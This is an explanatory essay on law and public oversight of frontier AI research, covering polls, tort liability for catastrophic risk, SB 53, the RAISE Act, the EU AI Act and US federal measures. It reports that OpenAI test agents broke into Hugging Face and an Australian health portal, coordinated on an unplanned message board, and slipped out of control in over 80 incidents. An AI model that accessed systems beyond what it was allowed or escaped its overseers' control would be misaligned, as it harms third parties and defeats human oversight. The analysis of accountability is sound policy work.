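OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to design ways for the public to help set rules for AI. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions and compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It found broad agreement. Where people disagreed with the document, OpenAI changed some passages and declined to change others.

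These exercises are worthwhile, since a chatbot with a billion users should not reflect only the tastes of people in San Francisco. But Jasanoff and colleagues' criticism of public consultations applies closely to them. The organisers set the agenda in advance, ask once and keep the final decision. Participants could say how a model should discuss abortion, but nobody asked them whether the company should train a more powerful one.

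The Statement on Superintelligence did raise that subject. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published it in October 2025 with signatures from leading AI scientists, politicians of left and right, religious leaders and celebrities. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Under the second condition, even a safe system would remain banned if the public did not want it. The statement does not specify which public must agree or how to measure its support.

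Opinion polls are the easiest measure, and in the United States they mostly favour caution.

| Poll | Who took part | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | About 3,100 US adults | 80% wanted rules for AI safety even if AI develops more slowly |
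| Quinnipiac, cited in October 2026 | Americans | 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" |
| The Wall Street Journal, cited in October 2026 | Americans | 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow for safeguards |

Austin cites the last two as evidence that officials have substituted their own preferences for the public's. The Gallup and Quinnipiac results are fairly convincing because both questions mentioned a drawback. But slower development is a minor drawback to somebody who isn't expecting a cure from it, and neither question mentioned China. The Journal's figure is harder to interpret because, as Austin describes it, the proposal combined two things. Somebody might want to stop a data centre that raises electricity prices but have no opinion about AI research. The Future of Life Institute has an obvious interest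 in the result of its own poll, although the other polls point the same way.

The Cambridge case is another reason to interpret polls with care. The city council first voted narrowly for a moratorium, but after 100 hours of evidence and argument, the eight residents on the review board agreed unanimously to let the DNA research continue. People who answer a poll question about AI in half a minute may also think differently after several months of deliberation. They might become less worried, as the Cambridge board did about DNA research, or more worried. Nobody has yet given a comparable panel on AI the time, access and authority to find out.

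American polls also leave out most of the people whom a global catastrophe would affect. A United Nations advisory body reported in 2024 that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, had joined none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance, while seven countries had joined all of them. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts from around the world and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state. It approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, where most frontier AI companies are based, voted against. The panel and the dialogue give countries without such companies a hearing. The panel can assess evidence and member states can discuss it at the dialogue, but neither body can inspect a company or stop a training run.

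### Who had something to withhold

| Case | Who decided | Who faced the risk | How outsiders got in | What changed | Did the work continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar | Molecular biologists | Laboratory staff and the public | Reporters and a few lawyers attended | Safety rules for research with NIH grants | Yes |
| Cambridge | The city council | Residents | Hearings, then a citizens' board | Stricter rules, later for companies too | Yes |
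| Trinity | The army and its scientists | People downwind, or everyone if the air had caught fire | They did not | Compensation decades later | Yes |
| SCoPEx | Harvard's team, then the launch site's owner | Nobody from the first flight, everybody if the technology came into use | A public letter | The flight never happened | No |
| Make Sunsets | The company | Hardly anyone, at the amounts released | A government acted after the launch | The company moved its launches | Yes |

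In every successful case, outsiders first had to learn about the work. Cambridge's residents learned of the laboratory from a newspaper, which had heard about it because Harvard's biologists were quarrelling. In AI, outsiders know who the leading companies are and roughly what they intend to build, but usually not what is happening inside them. OpenAI's research model had been using its unplanned message board for weeks before it attacked Hugging Face, and no city council could have held a hearing about something it didn't know was happening. Cambridge's councillors felt able to intervene because Nobel laureates were on both sides. Prominent AI scientists are just as divided, which may help outsiders intervene in AI too.

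Funding gives governments much less influence over AI research than it gave them over recombinant DNA research in 1975. The NIH could impose the Asilomar rules because scientists needed its grants, whereas AI companies raise their money from investors and customers. Governments buy a lot of AI and could attach conditions to their contracts, but a company that expects trillions of dollars from superintelligence may not care much about losing a government contract.

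AI depends on physical data centres, which need land, electricity and often water, and local authorities control some of these. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre that had drawn fierce opposition, and the developer continued with a revised plan outside the city. Ackerman's warning about basements in Belmont was mostly wrong about biologists, who wanted to stay near Harvard and MIT. It is more often right about data centres, because a model works just as well if it is trained in the next county. Zoning boards consider noise, water and electricity bills rather than misaligned AI. A site that is already running can host a new kind of research without anyone applying for a permit.

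That leaves public authorities whose jurisdiction companies cannot easily leave, mostly national governments. So far the companies have tried to set up their own regulation before governments act. Austin reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which the companies would fund and which would coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They say they have modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that nobody would supervise the new authority, whereas a federal agency supervises the stockbrokers' body. The scheme resembles Asilomar and shares its advantage that the people writing the rules understand the technology. But the NIH could cut off a grant, while the new authority would depend on the companies it was supposed to restrain.

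In 1976 Cambridge's city manager asked the universities to invite the health commissioner to their safety meetings and to send the minutes and building plans, and a 1977 ordinance set up a city committee to oversee the research. The AI equivalent would be a public official with the power to halt work while outsiders examine it and a legal right to attend a company's internal safety reviews, a right that Anthropic's embedded evaluators lack.

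## Who answers for the damage under the law as it stands?

The law can require a company to assess a danger, report it or get approval before going ahead (*prior duties*), and it can make the company pay for harm it has caused (*liability*). In late 2026, ordinary liability law covers accidents in private AI research, but it is weakest against the largest disasters. The prior duties are mainly to file reports, many of which the public never sees.

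### Fault, tigers and dynamite

People who suffer an accident can sue for compensation under *tort law*. They usually have to prove *negligence*, which means showing that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their loss. Under *strict liability*, they only have to show that the defendant's activity caused the loss, however careful the defendant was. American courts apply strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite and keeping wild animals. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that developing frontier AI belongs among them.

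Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, also used a wild animal as an example when he discussed the summer's AI break-ins with Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*. He said that if you own a tiger and don't lock the cage, you are responsible for what it does. The owner in his example is at fault for not locking the cage, but under strict liability the owner would have to pay even if the cage had been locked.

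Under strict liability, Hugging Face could win compensation by showing that OpenAI's agents caused its losses. To prove negligence, it would also have to show that a reasonable company would have contained the agents better. The warnings OpenAI missed would help show this, but victims usually learn of such warnings only if the company publishes them or a court orders it to hand over its records.

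Since 1 January 2026, California's Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still argue that they were careful or that nobody could have foreseen the accident, so the rule does not impose strict liability.

People can normally claim damages only if they have suffered harm, so nobody could claim them for a training run that endangered everyone without causing any harm. A state attorney general can sometimes act before harm occurs by asking a court to stop a *public nuisance*, an interference with rights that a whole community shares.

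### When the damage exceeds what a company owns

In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analysed what he called the *judgment-proof problem*. People who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it, because a court can take only what they have. A company worth $1 trillion that causes a $10 trillion loss can pay at most a tenth of it, which leaves the victims uncompensated for at least $9 trillion.

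Suppose the chance of this disaster is 1 percent, and an $8 billion precaution would halve it. The expected loss to the world would fall from $100 billion to $50 billion, so the precaution is well worth buying. Whether the company buys it depends on the liability rule.

| Whose accounts | Cost of the precaution | Expected saving | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | $8 billion | $50 billion | Yes |
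| The company's, under strict liability | $8 billion | $5 billion | No |
| The company's, under negligence | $8 billion | $10 billion | Yes |

Under strict liability, the company's expected payment falls only from $10 billion to $5 billion, because it would still have to pay if the disaster happened. Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution has been careful and owes nothing, so it saves the full $10 billion. So although strict liability makes it easier for victims to win, it can give a company with too few assets to cover the damage less reason to be careful. Shavell found the same general pattern.

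A negligence rule has only a limited advantage. If the precaution cost $20 billion, it would still be a bargain for the world, but the company would refuse it under either rule. A negligence rule also works only if a court can tell which precautions a careful company would have taken.

Strict liability also gives a company no financial reason to limit the damage from a disaster if even the reduced damage would bankrupt it. An emergency plan that cut the loss from $10 trillion to $2 trillion, for example, would save the company nothing. Compulsory insurance could help with medium-sized accidents, since insurers would charge careless companies more, but no insurer could pay for the worst ones.

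### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts charge companies for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. They would do this through a form of punitive damages, which are payments beyond what the victim lost. If an AI system caused a small accident that could easily have been much worse, the developer would pay for the harm and also for the uninsurable risk it had taken.

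A simplified version shows how this could work. Suppose a project has a 0.1 percent chance of causing the $10 trillion loss, of which the company could pay only $1 trillion. The expected loss that it would never pay for is 0.1 percent of $9 trillion, or $9 billion. If the project also has a 10 percent chance of a near miss, a court could recover that amount on average by charging $90 billion for each near miss. The general formula is

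D = p(L − A)/q

where D is the extra payment, p the chance of disaster, L the loss, A the company's assets and q the chance of a near miss.

This works only if near misses are much more common than disasters. The company cannot pay more than it owns, so in this example a near miss must be at least nine times as likely as a disaster. For extinction, no payment would be large enough. If each life is valued at $10 million, even an extinction risk far below 0.1 percent would justify bankrupting the company after a single near miss, which would in effect be a ban.

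Weil also favours strict liability. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal, says that current American law falls short because it requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. He is confident about that description but acknowledges that his remedies are much more controversial. He thinks most objections come from people who doubt the catastrophic risk or the proposal's political prospects.

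The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. If Hugging Face had lost $10 million and sued, that would allow punitive damages of about $90 million, a thousandth of the $90 billion in the example.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law can do only a limited amount about frontier AI, and should mostly be a "gap-filler" until regulators have proper rules. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability addresses the central problem directly, by making developers bear the risks they impose on others. Regulators must work out which precautions are worthwhile, whereas a company facing the full cost of its risks has reason to find out for itself.

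But Weil's scheme also requires someone to estimate the risk. A jury that put the chance of disaster at 0.01 percent instead of 0.1 percent would set the payment at $9 billion instead of $90 billion. AI experts' estimates of that chance differ by far more than a factor of ten. A company might also learn to prevent the small accidents that cost it money without making a catastrophe less likely.

Weil's scheme would also discourage companies from looking for and reporting near misses. Anthropic searched its own records in July and told companies about break-ins that they had not noticed. If that admission could have cost it $90 billion, its lawyers might have advised against the search. The scheme would therefore need a legal duty to report near misses, with penalties severe enough that hiding them would not be worth the risk. Because liability would depend on regulation in this way, the two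 are less opposed here than the dispute suggests.

### What followed the incidents of 2026

The break-ins of 2026 have led to investigations and lawsuits, but the main cases are still at an early stage. Prosecution is difficult because the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who *knowingly* access a computer without permission. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, who told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face attack, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. But no employee told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, would not bring charges under the present law.

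Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI and privacy, thinks companies will not be able to keep saying they did not know their agents might break into somebody's computers. The first company whose agents did this could say so, but Kajunju argues that after several such incidents, a company that runs the same kind of test knows what could happen. A court might reject this argument in a criminal case, because knowing that an accident is possible isn't the same as knowingly breaking in. The argument is much stronger in a negligence case, where the question is whether the company should have foreseen the danger.

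The FBI had announced no investigation by late September. Its director, Kash Patel, suggested to senators that it would focus on people who create models to commit crimes, which would exclude all the companies involved. But Tucker reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposed the exemption from liability that he said AI companies were asking for.

State officials moved faster. By 4 August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to keep all its records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). On 28 September, as part of a lawsuit it had filed in June, Florida asked a court to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. A judge who granted that request would be using a lawsuit to create a duty that applies before damage occurs.

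The next day, the legal charity Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under California law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST wants orders against further unauthorised access and is not asking for damages. LASST has to show that it was itself injured, and relies on the "dozens of hours of work" its staff spent briefing people about the attack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the charity sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not, for what he called "structural reasons". One might be that a company that hosts AI models needs good relations with the companies that make them. If so, a right to sue protects victims inside the AI industry less than it appears to.

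On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought the most important case. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and creating a public nuisance. It turns the objection about externalities into a legal claim, arguing that people who rely on the internet should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

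*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and the complaint gives Bonta's side. But the public learned the larger number only because an official with the power to demand information asked for it. Bonta also says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little beyond public material and redacted messages. OpenAI replied, in a statement to Boone for *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), that it had cooperated constructively, published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has.

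California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if a court counted each misleading statement to a customer separately, as California courts have done in other cases. The state also wants court orders making OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works, which would matter much more to the company than $400,000.

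### Reports that California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It places its heaviest duties on *large frontier developers*, companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally will evade human oversight. They must also review their risk assessments before they release a model or "use it extensively internally".

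A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These are normally due every three months, according to the California Legislature's analysis of *SB 53*. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly report on serious incidents, without naming the companies.

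California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could sue over a breach of the rules in SB 53, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a millionth of the value of a trillion-dollar company. Victims cannot sue under these rules. SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, find several weaknesses. SB 53 does not define "extensively", so a company has some discretion over when research becomes regulated use. The state receives summaries without the underlying test data and cannot check them independently. A company might also assess a model in January and then adjust it every day. By March the model could be much more capable, even though the company considered each change too small to report.

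The rules on reporting incidents have a further gap. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, along with cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control. Such deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a company could argue that it did not have to report a similar attack. The definition would exclude many of the near misses that Weil wants courts to punish.

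Members of the public can report incidents to the state as well, if they learn of them.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, has nearly the same rules on internal use as California's law, but its normal deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours. It also requires large developers to register with the state's Department of Financial Services and renew every two years, so officials at least know which companies to watch. According to Kwon and Casper, the act lacks whistleblower protections like California's and covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

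*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable to SB 53. It defends the approach as a way to gather evidence when acting too early could lock in bad rules and acting too late could be dangerous. Companies know most about the technology, so the law lets them design their own precautions, and government bodies then check what they say. But the report also says that California must strengthen independent testing, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. Kwon and Casper's criticism is compatible with this, because the law has so far done much more to let companies design their own precautions than to have their claims checked.

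### Does the EU AI Act cover a model nobody can buy?

The European Union's AI Act could be much stronger. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, including by demanding information from companies. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, so a company with revenue of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion. Lawyers disagree about whether the rules apply to models that a company never releases.

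The EU AI Act covers companies that *place on the market* a general-purpose model or *put into service* an AI system. Putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use", so on its face the Act can cover internal use of a system but not of a bare model. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* argues that employees don't use bare models, because the company first builds the model into a system with tools and permissions. According to Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

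A company could reply with three exceptions:

- Recital 97 also leaves out models used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.
- Article 2(6) exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service.

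Kwon and Casper think Article 2(6) was meant for work such as safety experiments, and would not cover AI that speeds up the development of commercial models. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, analyzes the same articles for Apollo Research and finds the scientific exception particularly complicated. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, asks whether the research model behind the Hugging Face attack is exempt, and warns that companies cannot assume that models they keep in-house are exempt.

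The law seems to cover internal models when a company's European staff use an AI agent to build products that the company will sell. The case is weaker for a model that a few researchers use only in San Francisco, because the most natural reading of the law concerns a company's own use within the EU. Test runs like OpenAI's are even harder to include, because the exclusion in Article 2(8) explicitly mentions testing. Courts have not yet settled any of these questions.

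Even if the Act applies, Kwon and Casper find that regulators would learn less about an internal model than about a released one. Companies that sign the code of practice accompanying the Act must report serious incidents throughout a model's life, but they have to give the AI Office a detailed report on a model's abilities only when they place it on the market. For an internal model, the Office would mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures.

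### What the US government can require

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The government has not published the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and says it is unclear which models the framework covers, who may see it and whether companies may share models with other governments. Officials were still declining to say more in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

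Access before release does not cover models that stay in-house. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders also cannot tell whether the government has looked at the models that worry them, or what it would do if it found a danger.

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent auditor check them, and set up a board committee to consider the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord says that turning these steps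 into law may make sense over time.

Controls on internal work could in principle cover unreleased models. But the auditor reports its findings to the company's own board, and the accord sets no penalty for ignoring them. The accord could still gain some legal force indirectly. Bonta's case against OpenAI rests partly on the claim that the company's public promises about safety were deceptive, and a company that signed the accord and ignored it might face the same accusation. That risk gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make few of them.

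Congress had three major AI proposals before it on 4 December 2026, and none was law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
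- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Of the three proposals, Transformer describes only the SAFE AI draft as combining oversight inside companies with liability to outsiders. Approval under the MONITOR Act comes at release, so much would depend on what other duties apply before then. An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But it defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company, so its ban on deploying a model that breaks the rules would never apply to a model that stays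 in-house.

### Harm that crosses a border

People abroad can sue in American courts if they can prove their case. British Columbia has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the company could have prevented a school shooting in the province by warning police about the attacker's use of ChatGPT. A provincial government can afford to sue, but a small firm in Kenya would find it much harder if an AI agent destroyed its records, and it might never learn which company's agent was responsible.

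A state can also bring a claim against another state. In the usual precedent, a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State from the 1920s. Canada and the United States agreed to let a tribunal settle the dispute. In 1941 it held that no state may let people use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Canada had to pay for the damage, and the smelter had to limit its smoke. International courts have since developed this rule into a general duty of states to take reasonable care that activities under their control do not cause significant environmental harm abroad.

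Applying this to AI would be possible but difficult. Bot Mutiny reports that an OpenAI agent got into a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia would first have to show serious harm, and looking at data might not count. It would then have to show that the United States had failed to take reasonable care, and states disagree about how far that duty extends to computer networks. The American government would find it harder now than in the spring to say that it knew of no such danger. Australia would also need a court to hear the case. The United States has not accepted the general authority of the International Court of Justice since the 1980s, so it would probably have to consent to the case, as Canada did over the smelter.

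Spaceflight has a clearer rule. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state must pay for any damage on the ground caused by an object launched into space by the state itself or by a private company from its territory, whether or not anybody was at fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981. But only states can claim under the convention, and its claims commission's decision binds the two states only if both have agreed to that beforehand.

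A similar treaty on AI would reduce the judgment-proof problem, because the US government could pay far more than any company. It would also give governments a strong reason to supervise private research, as they supervise private launches. But if taxpayers covered the damage and the government recovered nothing from the developer, the developer would be no more careful than before. States would also have to agree on whose AI had caused the harm, which is harder for a program copied across many countries than for a satellite.

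No such treaty exists. The EU comes closest to protecting people outside the United States, since it can fine an American company that wants to do business in Europe. From 9 December 2026, new European rules also make it easier for individuals to claim compensation for defective software. Those rules cover products a company has put on the market or into service, so they may not help people harmed by a model still in the laboratory.

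| Instrument | Who must be told | Who can impose a penalty | Can those harmed start proceedings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence and strict liability | Nobody in advance | A court | Yes, if they can prove a loss and its cause |
| California's unfair competition and nuisance laws | Nobody in advance | A court, usually at the attorney general's request | Sometimes, if they have suffered an injury of their own |
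| SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services, mostly in confidence | A court, at the attorney general's request | No |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | A court, at the attorney general's request | No |
| EU AI Act, if it applies | The AI Office | The European Commission | No, though they can complain to regulators |
| Federal testing framework | The US government, before release | Unknown | No known way |
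| White House accord | A committee of the company's own board | Nobody | No |
| The three proposals in Congress | A new federal regulator | The federal government | Perhaps, under the SAFE AI draft |
| Duty not to cause cross-border harm | Possibly the state at risk | A tribunal can order payment if both states accept its authority | Only through their government |
| Space Liability Convention, which does not cover AI | Nobody in advance | A commission can set compensation | Only through a government |
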